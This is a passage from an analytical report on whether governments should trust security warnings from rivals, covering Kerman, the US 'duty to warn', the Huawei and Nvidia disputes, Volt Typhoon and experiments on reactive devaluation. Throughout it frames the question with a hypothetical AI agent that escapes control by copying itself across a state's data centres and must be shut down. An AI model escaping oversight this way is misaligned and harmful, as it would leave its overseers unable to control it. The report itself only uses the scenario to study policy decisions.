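The Iranian case is the hardest to judge. On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers in Kerman, Iran, attacked a crowd commemorating Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general whom the United States had killed in 2020. Islamic State claimed responsibility. Three weeks later, an American official said that the United States had privately warned Iran of a terrorist threat inside the country. CBS News (2024) reported that the warning came a week before the bombing. Israel National News (2024), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the warning was early enough and specific enough about the location that Iran might have prevented the attack or reduced the deaths.

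Several other outlets carried the story, but they quoted the same statement or other unnamed American officials, so they add little independent confirmation. The official quoted in The Independent's *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* did not say how the message reached Iran, which has no diplomatic relations with the United States. Iran denied the whole story, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (2024).

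Kerman therefore isn't a clear case of a government dismissing a true warning. Iran may have received the warning and done nothing, or tried and failed to stop the bombers. The message may also have got lost before it reached anyone who could act on it. Iran's leaders would have found it humiliating to admit that the country that killed Soleimani had tried to protect his mourners, so the denial is weak evidence too.

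### The duty to warn

The United States warned Russia and Iran under a policy called the "duty to warn". An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) traces the emphasis on sharing such warnings to al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed mostly Kenyans. In July 2015, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, made the duty a formal directive.

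According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), a US intelligence agency with credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. This duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to places as well as people. An agency can withhold a warning if it would unduly endanger the agency's sources, methods or operations, or if the victim already knows about the threat. It can also deliver the warning anonymously.

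The directive was still on the official list in April 2026 (ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*). Congress has written part of the duty into law, but only for Americans inside the United States (PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*), so adversaries are relying on a policy that a later director could change.

A standing rule like this should make warnings more believable, because if American agencies have to warn everybody, a warning to Russia is little evidence of what they want from Russia. But outsiders can't check how faithfully the agencies follow the rule. After Saudi officials killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, two press-freedom groups sued to find out whether American agencies had known of the danger and warned him. The Knight Institute's collection *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"* reports that the CIA and three other agencies would not confirm or deny that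 they had relevant records.

The directive also wouldn't clearly apply to a shutdown request. An AI agent copying itself through data centres is not an impending killing, unless perhaps it is about to interfere with something like a hospital. Even if the duty did apply, American agencies could waive it to protect the source that told them what was running there.

The United States had given Russia true warnings before, and Putin had publicly thanked it for information that helped stop attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019. By 2024, he also knew how accurate American intelligence on his plans for Ukraine had been. The FSB's quick action over the synagogue suggests that its officers, at least, took American information seriously. But this record showed only that the Americans were well informed, and Putin's complaint was about their motives. A rival's reputation for honesty can survive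 a war, but a leader who thinks the rival wants to destroy his country may still distrust a warning he expects to be accurate.

Governments other than Russia's have reacted the same way. In 2004, American officials told Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela of a plot to kill him. A former American diplomat described the government as "suspicious and incredulous".

The United States has also mishandled a rival's warning. In 2011, Russia's FSB told American officials that Tamerlan Tsarnaev was a follower of extremist groups. The officials decided that he was no threat in the United States, where he lived, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. An American government review found that officials had not followed up the warning adequately. But they had not dismissed it as a trick, so this looks more like an ordinary failure to investigate than suspicion of Russia.

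### Allowing for hindsight

People remember these warnings because disasters followed. A government that acts on a true warning and prevents an attack may never be able to prove that the attack would have happened. People mostly forget false warnings and the governments that were right to ignore them. We therefore can't use the famous dismissals, or the famous deceptions, to estimate how common such cases are.

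The receivers also had to judge each warning before they knew the outcome. In 1941, at most one of the many predicted dates could be right, and each time a date passed quietly, the next warning must have seemed less convincing. In Moscow on 10 March 2024, the embassy's alert would have looked like a false alarm. The gunmen may even have waited because of the extra guards and dogs, in which case heeding the warning helped make it look false.

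A more important difference is that acting on the American warnings would have been less disruptive than a shutdown. The Americans wanted Russia and Iran to be vigilant, which would have meant more guards and perhaps a cancelled concert or ceremony. In the earlier example of the 18 requests, B lost 5 points by shutting down, or 45 if the warning was a pretext, and 100 by ignoring a true warning. Suppose that posting extra guards loses B 0.1 points and gives A nothing to exploit. If the guards would stop the attack, B should post them whenever the chance that the warning is true is above one in a thousand. For a shutdown, the chance has to be above 5 per cent even if B is sure that A is honest, and above 32 per cent if B thinks that any false warning would be a pretext.

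If a government thought each warning had a 20 per cent chance of being true, it would be foolish to leave the concert hall unguarded, but it might be right to keep its data centres running. The Crocus City Hall attack is therefore a strong argument for checking a rival's warning, but a much weaker argument for obeying a shutdown request.

The two older cases are closer to a shutdown because the governments had more to lose by acting. Stalin would have had to mobilise an army on the German border, which he feared would provoke the attack he was trying to avoid. China would have had to confront its most important partner. Both refused to do what the warning seemed to require, whereas Russia in 2024 at least raided a cell and searched some bags. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit the idea that governments are more willing to act on a rival's warning when they have little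 to lose by acting.

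## Case reports: Huawei and other disputed security warnings

The warnings about Hitler, Ukraine and Crocus City Hall eventually proved true. Many security warnings between rivals are never tested so clearly. Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest makers of telecoms equipment. For more than a decade, American officials have warned that it endangers any country that builds its phone networks with Huawei equipment. Chinese officials reply that the United States exaggerates the danger to hold back a successful competitor.

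People often conflate three claims about Huawei. The first is that its equipment was insecure, so a skilled hacker from anywhere could break into it. The second is that the Chinese state had already used the equipment to spy. The third is that the Chinese state could in future make Huawei help it spy or switch off a network. Engineers can investigate the first claim by looking for insecure code, and an intelligence agency might confirm the second by catching a rival spying through the equipment. But no test of the equipment can show what a company would do if its government gave it an order.

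### The congressional report of 2012

In February 2011, Huawei published an open letter to the American government that denied the security concerns and asked for a full investigation. The House Intelligence Committee carried one out. *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications*, by the committee's two leaders, Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to use its telecoms companies against the United States. The report advised the government to keep equipment from Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE out of sensitive systems, and urged American companies to buy elsewhere.

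The committee argued mainly from what China could make Huawei do. It complained that the companies had not answered its questions properly, and it put further evidence in a classified annex. The public part contained no proven case of the Chinese state spying through Huawei's equipment. Reuters reported later that month that a separate White House review had also found no clear evidence of such spying, although the reviewers thought the equipment was risky because hackers could exploit its weaknesses.

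Huawei, ZTE and Chinese officials rejected the committee's findings within days (Burt 2012, *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*). *China Cyber Threat*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation (Scissors and Bucci 2012), told Congress to consider the committee's advice but not to treat it as an excuse for protectionism.

### American spies inside Huawei

In March 2014, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The documents showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network. According to IEEE Spectrum, NSA hackers had reached servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen by 2010, read employees' emails, including those of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and copied the source code of some products.

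The NSA operation code-named Shotgiant had two aims. One, according to a 2010 document cited by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), was to find any links between Huawei and the Chinese army. The other was to spy on Huawei's customers. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perloth, 2014) quotes the agency's explanation that "many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products". HeraldNet lists Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba among the countries of interest. The agency could also have used this access for cyberattacks if the president ordered it.

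The Americans were warning the world about spying through Huawei's equipment while planning to do it themselves. That was hypocritical, and it gave Chinese officials an excellent reason to distrust the motive behind the warning. But it did not show that the equipment was safe. If the NSA could break in using stolen source code, the people who wrote the code could presumably do so more easily, and so could a government able to give them orders.

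The NSA had feared that Huawei's equipment would help China intercept communications, but the documents published after the leak did not record whether the agency had found any sign of this, according to a passage reproduced by the surveillance blog emptywheel (2014). This gap was awkward for Washington, because an agency that had read the founder's email might have found proof if there was any. The NSA might have found proof and kept it secret to protect its access, although that reason became weaker once the break-in was public.

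### What the British inspectors found

Britain tried to manage the risk by inspecting Huawei's equipment. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), a laboratory in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff had British security clearances, and an oversight board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on its work every year.

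The board's early reports were reassuring, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) gave only "limited assurance" that Britain had the risks under control. One problem was that inspectors read source code, the instructions programmers write, whereas phone masts run a version that a computer has translated from it. When the inspectors translated the source code themselves, they could not reliably reproduce the version Huawei had shipped, so they could not be sure they had inspected the software running in British networks.

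The *Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher. Huawei had made no material progress on the earlier problems, and the inspectors had found new ones. One product contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a free code library for encrypting connections. Whenever someone discovers a flaw in the library, engineers have to find and fix every affected copy. The board again offered only limited assurance, but added that the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

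Readers drew different conclusions from the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board report. Caixin Global's *Huawei Risks Come from Poor Design, Not State Interference, U.K. Watchdog Finds* (2019) put the finding favorable to Huawei in its headline. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted the same sentence on interference and pointed out that the level of assurance was essentially unchanged. The law firm Skadden (2019) told its clients that the findings bolstered, with significant technical detail, the concerns American officials had raised.

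The inspectors had strong evidence that the equipment was insecure. Their finding on interference was narrower than Huawei's supporters suggested. It concerned where the defects came from and did not rule out that Chinese spies had used them. The software was so badly written that a government wanting secret access would not have needed to plant a backdoor.

The British experience is also discouraging for State B in the running example. The inspectors had years, Huawei's source code and at least some cooperation from the company, and still struggled to confirm what was running on the machines.

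### A danger offered for sale

On 15 May 2019, President Trump declared a national emergency over threats to communications technology, in an order covering what Americans could buy. At the same time, the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which prevents American companies from selling to a listed company without a licence. Walsroder Zeitung's *Hochrisiko Huawei* (2026) describes the emergency declaration as still having effects in Germany seven years later.

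Eight days later, Trump told reporters that Huawei was "very dangerous" from a security and military standpoint. He then said he could imagine it being part of a trade deal with China. In June, after meeting Xi Jinping in Osaka, he announced that American companies could sell to Huawei again if the sales raised no great national security problem.

These remarks made the warning less credible. A government that believes a rival can listen to its allies' phone calls should be reluctant to drop the matter in return for soybean sales. Anyone who heard the offer could conclude that American officials had overstated the danger, or had made it up to have something to trade. American allies also worried that Washington, which was pressing them to replace Huawei's equipment at great expense, might settle with Beijing after they had paid.

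But governments do bargain over real dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated away missiles that could have destroyed each other's cities. Trump may have believed that Huawei was dangerous but that a large trade deal was worth more, or he may have expected security promises as part of the deal. He could also have relaxed the blacklisting without letting Huawei into American networks, because selling chips to Huawei for its phones is different from buying its phone masts.

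I think the remarks were therefore good evidence of Trump's priorities but weak evidence about the equipment.

They did so much harm because most people could not see the secret intelligence and had to judge the warning by how sincere it seemed.

If State A offered to withdraw its shutdown request in return for lower tariffs, B should become much more suspicious, because if the agent were real, it would threaten A too, and lower tariffs would not stop it. An offer to pay B for the lost computing would be a costly signal and should make B less suspicious.

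### Britain changes its mind

In February 2020, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly get into mobile networks around the world. Equipment makers have to build in interfaces for police wiretaps, and only the network's operator is supposed to control these interfaces. The officials said Huawei had kept access for itself since 2009. Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, said the United States had evidence of this capability, but the officials published none of that evidence and did not identify a network in which Huawei had used the capability. Huawei denied the charge.

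If the officials were right, Huawei had built a back door, which is much worse than writing bad code. But they were still describing something Huawei could do. The United States had shared its intelligence with the British government late in 2019, but in January 2020 that government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks.

Six months later, the government reversed that decision. It told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The main change in the meantime was that the United States had tightened its sanctions in May to stop factories anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the risk.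 The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) noted that it had no input into the government's decisions.

American sanctions had thus helped make the American warning true. This must have looked rigged to a Chinese official, particularly when Trump claimed on the day of the announcement that he had personally talked many countries out of using Huawei. The Observer then reported that British officials had privately told Huawei that the ban was partly geopolitical. The NCSC's reasoning could still be sound, because untested parts are a risk no matter who is to blame for them.

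### New restrictions in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since extended its restrictions beyond Huawei's own products. As of June 2026, no rule stopped companies from selling Americans a smartphone with a Huawei-designed chip (Alper and Jackson, 2026, *US telecoms watchdog to vote on barring sales of devices with parts*). On 22 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, voted to bar devices that contain key hardware from companies on its list of security risks (CNA, 2026, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*). In October, it also voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*).

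*The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) observes that the FCC's list, which used to name particular risky suppliers, now restricts entire categories of foreign-made technology. In December 2025, for instance, the FCC added foreign-made drones, including those from allied countries. Some of these may depend on Chinese parts, but a rule that also shields American factories from allied competitors is easier for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism than the original warning about Huawei.

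European governments disagree about how far to go in removing Huawei's equipment. *US urges NATO allies to use defence funds to replace Huawei* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American official suggested the idea in June 2026, and that it won little support. In January, the European Commission had already proposed a law that would require operators to remove high-risk suppliers from mobile networks (European Parliament, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, 2026). Operators would have up to 36 months, but Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G* reports that member states want more flexibility.

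The Commission also wanted the power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. In May, a Chinese trade body objected to the draft's "non-technical risk" factors, which tie a company's risk to its home country (Xinhua's *China's int'l trade promotion body voices opposition to EU's cybersecurity act revision* (2026)). The objection concerns what China could make a company do. Supporters of the draft can point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. Huawei says the law does not oblige it to install back doors, and Ren has said that he would refuse to spy on customers. Outsiders can't test that promise unless the Chinese government first asks him to spy.

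At the end of November, EU governments reportedly dropped the plan to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Politico report that the governments feared economic retaliation from Beijing. They kept the power to ban individual companies, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that Huawei still faces exclusion. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that failing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's influence.

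Commercial interests can evidently lead governments to understate a warning as well as exaggerate it. If European governments understated a real concern to protect their exports, then ignoring a mild warning is no safer than ignoring a harsh one.

### Nvidia and the fear of a remote switch

China has also issued warnings about American hardware. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) noted that Washington had lifted a ban on selling the chip only weeks earlier.

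The regulator based its suspicions partly on what Americans had said. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions and experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May that would require location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, wanted to go further and stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls.

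A location check can work without a satellite receiver. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This gives only a rough location, and nobody can use it to turn the chip off. A licence check at start-up could disable the chip, because the issuer could refuse to renew the licence.

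Foster's idea would matter for a shutdown request because, if B's chips needed A's permission to start, B's engineers might be unable to restart them after 72 hours. Nobody has shown that H20s work this way, but an official who had read about the proposal could reasonably want to rule out the possibility. B could check by restarting a few machines before turning off the rest.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post that August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it added that chips should not have such features. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but it would also have lost customers everywhere if researchers had found a hidden switch. Its denial could not rule out that a future American law might require it to build one.

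The regulator does not appear to have published evidence of a back door in the H20. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Beijing also wanted those companies to use Chinese chips, many of which Huawei makes, so an American could easily call the security warning a pretext.

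China's fear of tracking had some basis. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch people diverting them to China. The trackers were separate devices, not functions of the chips, and could not switch anything off. That December, Nvidia said it had built optional software that would let customers check where their chips were.

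Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The government had restricted such chips on security grounds, so it was again offering to allow something it had called dangerous in exchange for money. It has since tightened its controls on advanced chips.

### Volt Typhoon

Chinese officials have accused the United States of making up a hacking campaign. In May 2023, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint warning about hackers whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, American agencies said that the group worked for the Chinese state and had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, keeping access to some for at least five years. They believed that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis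 or war.

The hackers were hard to spot because they used little malicious software. They logged in with stolen passwords, used the administrative tools already on their victims' computers, and sent their traffic through hijacked routers in American homes and small offices.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published three reports in 2024 that called all this a fabrication. In April, it accused American politicians, intelligence agencies and companies of using the story to win money from Congress and defame China (Global Times' *GT exclusive*, 2024). The foreign ministry endorsed the centre's view that Volt Typhoon was really an international ransomware group (*Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up*, 2024). In July, CVERC researchers alleged that an American company had altered its earlier findings to cover up the truth (Global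 Times' *GT exclusive*, 2024).

The October report, CVERC (2024), repeated the accusation. The Hacker News (2024) quotes its claim to have "ironclad evidence" that the United States runs false flag operations to hide its own cyberattacks. The evidence it cited included Marble, a CIA tool that WikiLeaks had published in 2017. Marble could disguise the origin of malicious software and insert text in Chinese, Russian and other languages.

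Parts of this argument are reasonable. American agencies do want larger budgets, and when the first report appeared, Congress was about to vote on renewing an important surveillance power. Marble was real, but it shows only that the CIA could disguise malicious software. Treating that ability as evidence that the CIA did so here is the same kind of argument from capability that China rejects when Americans use it against Huawei. Marble is also a poor explanation for Volt Typhoon, because the hackers left little malicious software to disguise.

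The ransomware theory is weaker still. Ransomware gangs lock victims' files and demand money, whereas Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years and is not known to have demanded any. CVERC relied partly on internet addresses that appeared in research on a ransomware gang, but many hackers can route their traffic through the same hijacked machines.

There is strong evidence that the break-ins happened. In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had obtained court permission to delete the hackers' software from hundreds of American routers. Dragos, an industrial security company, later described finding the group in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts, where the hackers had been for more than 300 days.

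The public has less evidence that the Chinese state was responsible. The Five Eyes agencies share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present understood the remarks as an admission and a warning over Taiwan. This account came from American sources, and China continued to publicly deny involvement. Still, the American explanation fits the known facts much better than the Chinese one.

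CVERC's website describes it as China's only specialised agency for responding to computer viruses, according to Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024), so Beijing might well ask it to examine an American shutdown request in an AI emergency. If the American warning was true, CVERC's staff would have to tell their superiors so after publicly calling an earlier one a swindle. American officials would also be strongly suspicious if Beijing asked Washington to switch off three data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, because they would immediately think of Volt Typhoon.

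### How much a motive should count

As in the example of the 18 requests, a selfish motive makes A's warning less informative but does not settle whether it is true. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a runaway agent, and that A would report a real one 90 per cent of the time. If A had no wish to harm B, it might raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the cases where there was no agent, and its warning would raise B's estimate to 90 per cent. If A also wanted to slow B down, it might raise a false alarm in 60 per cent of those cases. Its warning would still raise B's estimate, but only to 60 per cent.

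The Huawei dispute has lasted so long partly because its most important claim is about what the company might do under orders it may never receive. Governments could act on that possibility without proof because they had time to spread out the cost. Britain gave its operators seven years to remove the equipment. B would have only hours to act on a shutdown request from A, but A's claim would be about the present, so B's engineers could start checking it immediately.

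## Experiments: how people judge proposals from an adversary

Chinese officials who rejected the American account of Volt Typhoon knew its contents and its author, so nobody can tell from their reaction how much the author mattered. Experimenters can find out by attributing the same proposal to different authors. An older study of one official's speeches describes an extreme case, in which no friendly act seemed to change his mind.

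### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) uses the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, to study how a leader's general beliefs shape his picture of an enemy. Leaders act on their image of a situation, which may be wrong, and Holsti cites the suggestion that many international conflicts are really between distorted images of states.

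Holsti coded roughly 3,500 assertions that Dulles made about the Soviet Union in more than 400 speeches, press conferences and other documents. He sorted them by subject: how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how well its policies were succeeding, and Dulles's general opinion of it. He could then see which views changed together over the years.

When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, and his general opinion of it hardly improved. For example, after the Soviet government announced in May 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, a reporter asked Dulles whether he would prefer the Soviets to keep those men in uniform. He answered that he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

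People who assume an opponent's inherent bad faith treat even its friendly acts as proof of hostility. If State A offered to turn off some of its own data centres, an official in State B who thought this way would conclude that A had computing power to spare. If A offered compensation, the official would assume that A expected to gain more than it was paying.

Dulles may have been partly right, since the Soviet Union did have economic reasons to shrink its army. But he could attribute threats to Soviet hostility and concessions to Soviet weakness, so Moscow could do very little to change his mind. His public statements are also an imperfect guide to his beliefs, because he had to persuade Congress to keep paying for defence.

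Dulles's view was not completely fixed. According to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, he and President Eisenhower revised their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology in 1956, after years of change that had begun with Stalin's death in 1953. B, however, would have to answer a shutdown request within hours.

### One plan, several authors

Dulles was judging real Soviet acts, so his doubts could have come from the acts themselves. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the proposal the same and changing only who was said to have made it. They were studying reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

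*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses a study in which researchers stopped pedestrians in California and described a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. They told some people that President Reagan had proposed it, some that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had, and others that it came from a group of unnamed policy analysts. Of those told the plan was Reagan's, 90 per cent considered it even-handed or good for the United States, compared with 80 per cent for the analysts and 44 per cent for Gorbachev.

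The analysts are a useful control because they show how much of the gap between the two leaders could come from Americans trusting their own president. Reagan's name raised the neutral figure by only 10 points, while Gorbachev's lowered it by 36.

Another experiment kept the author the same too. Students at Stanford were campaigning for the university to sell its investments in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The researchers described two compromises. The university could immediately sell its shares in companies that worked with the South African army or police, or it could set a deadline and sell all of these investments if apartheid had not been reformed by then.

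Students were less likely to consider a plan the bigger concession when told that the university was about to adopt it. Among students told nothing about the university's preference, 69 per cent thought the immediate sale was the bigger concession. This rose to 85 per cent among those told that the university was about to choose the deadline, and fell to 40 per cent among those told that it was about to choose the immediate sale.

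In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested the idea in an ongoing conflict, using plans from actual negotiations. In the first study, Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli government plan when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both judged a Palestinian plan, and each group rated it lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side.

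The second study also compared Jewish "hawks" with "doves", who were more willing to compromise with the Palestinians. When Maoz and colleagues attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish hawks both thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks devalued a proposal from their own government, so simple loyalty to one's nation can't explain the results. People seem to care whether a proposal's author shares their goals.

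An adversary's reaction can have a similar effect. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had offered the Palestinians. They rated the concession more favourably when the report said the Palestinians had rejected it than when it said they had accepted it. So if A's government celebrated B's agreement to a shutdown, people in B might turn against the decision.

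*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found reactive devaluation again in three large experiments that also tested other biases, and groups were as susceptible as individuals. The bias doesn't appear everywhere, though, as the Jewish doves show. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) found that people can also get past the belief that whatever helps an opponent must hurt their own side, when they understand that an agreement has to be acceptable to both sides to be carried out.

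### Is this a bias at all?

The same article points out that treating "good for them" as a sign of "bad for us" can be rational. If people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is some evidence of its worth to them.

The Californian pedestrians knew little about nuclear weapons and had only a short description of the plan. It was sensible for them to consider that Gorbachev's well-informed advisers were unlikely to let him propose something that put his country at a disadvantage.

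A rough calculation shows how much distrust the result required. Suppose a pedestrian puts the chance that the plan is fair to the United States at 80 per cent when it comes from the analysts, and at 44 per cent when it comes from Gorbachev. These figures are actually shares of people, so treating them as one person's confidence is a simplification. The odds that the plan is fair then fall from 4 to 1 to a little under 1 to 1. To justify that drop, the pedestrian must think the ratio of unfair to fair plans would be about five times as high for Gorbachev as for the analysts. That seems to me too suspicious of a leader who needed American agreement, but it wasn't crazy in the middle of the Cold War.

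The Stanford result is harder to excuse, because the students knew both plans and had dealt with the university for years. The university had presumably picked the plan that burdened it less, so a student could reasonably take its choice as a hint about which concession was smaller. That might justify a modest change of opinion, but it is a weak reason to reverse the ranking of two plans whose terms everyone could read.

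Maoz and colleagues' third study looked at another explanation, that people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. A promise to withdraw troops "as soon as conditions allow" means something different from a government that wants to leave than from one that wants to stay. Considering the source is reasonable when the terms are vague and their author will apply them. In a shutdown request, "72 hours" is fairly clear, but "until the danger has passed" would let A decide when B could turn its machines back on. B could avoid much of this problem by insisting on exact terms.

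The experiments clearly show that people judge a proposal partly by who made it, but they show less clearly that people give this too much weight. To show a bias, a researcher has to find people discounting a proposal by more than its author's identity can justify, or discounting evidence that the author could not have influenced.

B can make the second mistake quite easily, by counting A's hostility twice. Suppose its officials would put the chance of a runaway agent at 50 per cent if a neutral country had reported it, and they distrust A by the same factor of five. If A reports it, they should put the chance at 17 per cent. In the earlier example of the 18 requests, B should comply above 32 per cent even if every false warning is a pretext, so here it should refuse.

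Now B's own engineers find evidence eight times more likely to appear if the warning is true than if it is false. This should raise the officials' confidence in the warning to 62 per cent, and B should shut the sites down. But an official may discount the engineers' evidence by another factor of five simply because A told them where to look. His confidence then reaches only 24 per cent, and he refuses. Stalin did something like this in 1941, when he blamed Britain for a report from his own intelligence service.

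The second discount would be fair only if the official had a separate reason to think A had faked the evidence, such as signs that A's hackers had reached the same machines.

### Why costly signals may miss the people who need them

A could try to overcome B's distrust with a signal that requires sacrifice, such as a matching shutdown at home, but experiments suggest its effect depends a good deal on who observes it.

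In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun used two survey experiments to test how the American public responds to costly signals from an adversary. The experiments concerned the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who needed reassurance least, so signals meant to bring people together pushed their opinions further apart.

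Kertzer and his co-authors see this as motivated scepticism, in which people accept information that fits their beliefs and look for reasons to reject the rest. That may well be right, but an unequal response does not prove it. Suppose A makes a sacrifice that an honest government is three times as likely to make as a dishonest one. An official who gave A a 50 per cent chance of being honest should now give it 75 per cent. A colleague who started at 5 per cent should rise to about 14. Both have treated the evidence the same way, yet the gap between them has grown from 45 points to 61.

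The sceptic in this example does revise his estimate, and a second and third signal would bring it to about 32 and then 59 per cent. Under inherent bad faith, his estimate would stay the same or move the wrong way. One signal may not be enough to distinguish a stubborn sceptic from someone who will not change his mind, so A would have to keep sending signals, if the agent left enough time.

Politicians may respond in much the same way. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Costly signals changed the politicians' judgements as well as the public's, but some politicians found the signals much more credible than others did. The difference depended more on their general attitudes to foreign policy than on their military or political experience.

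In that experiment, people judged whether a country seemed determined to stand firm in a dispute. A has nearly the opposite problem, because it has to convince B that it means no harm. An act can be good evidence of determination but poor evidence of harmless intent. If A put its armed forces on alert, for instance, B would believe that A was serious and probably worry more about why.

### Seeing the request from the other side

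If B's officials are too suspicious, an obvious remedy is to ask them to imagine A's position. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tried this with survey respondents in China and the United States. They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking, especially among the Chinese respondents.

Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people wanted, but often towards escalation. One plausible reason is that imagining a rival's thoughts doesn't reveal what the rival thinks. An official in B might picture A's leaders as frightened people trying to stop an agent, or as people watching B catch up and wondering how to slow it down. If he already believes one of these stories, the exercise makes it more vivid.

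Perspective-taking worked better in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, which surveyed 6,292 people about international cooperation. Asking people to consider other countries' viewpoints modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among those with weak attachments to a political party. The two results may be compatible, since joining an international agreement is less frightening than facing a military rival. Given these results, A still has little reason to hope that asking B's hardliners to consider A's viewpoint would win them over.

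Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, also warns American officials about relying on perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperceptions. Her monograph reviews behavioural research on how Americans and Chinese perceive their surroundings and each other, including similarities and differences. The survey measured opinions at one time, and Chinese respondents had particular reasons to worry about the United States, so the stronger Chinese result does not establish a fixed national trait.

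A's officials might do better to ask B what evidence it would accept than to try to imagine the answer.

### Committees under time pressure

B's leader would probably decide together with ministers and engineers. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues found that the biases were not significantly weaker in groups, whether the groups were hierarchical or made up of equals. Diverse groups did about as badly as uniform ones.

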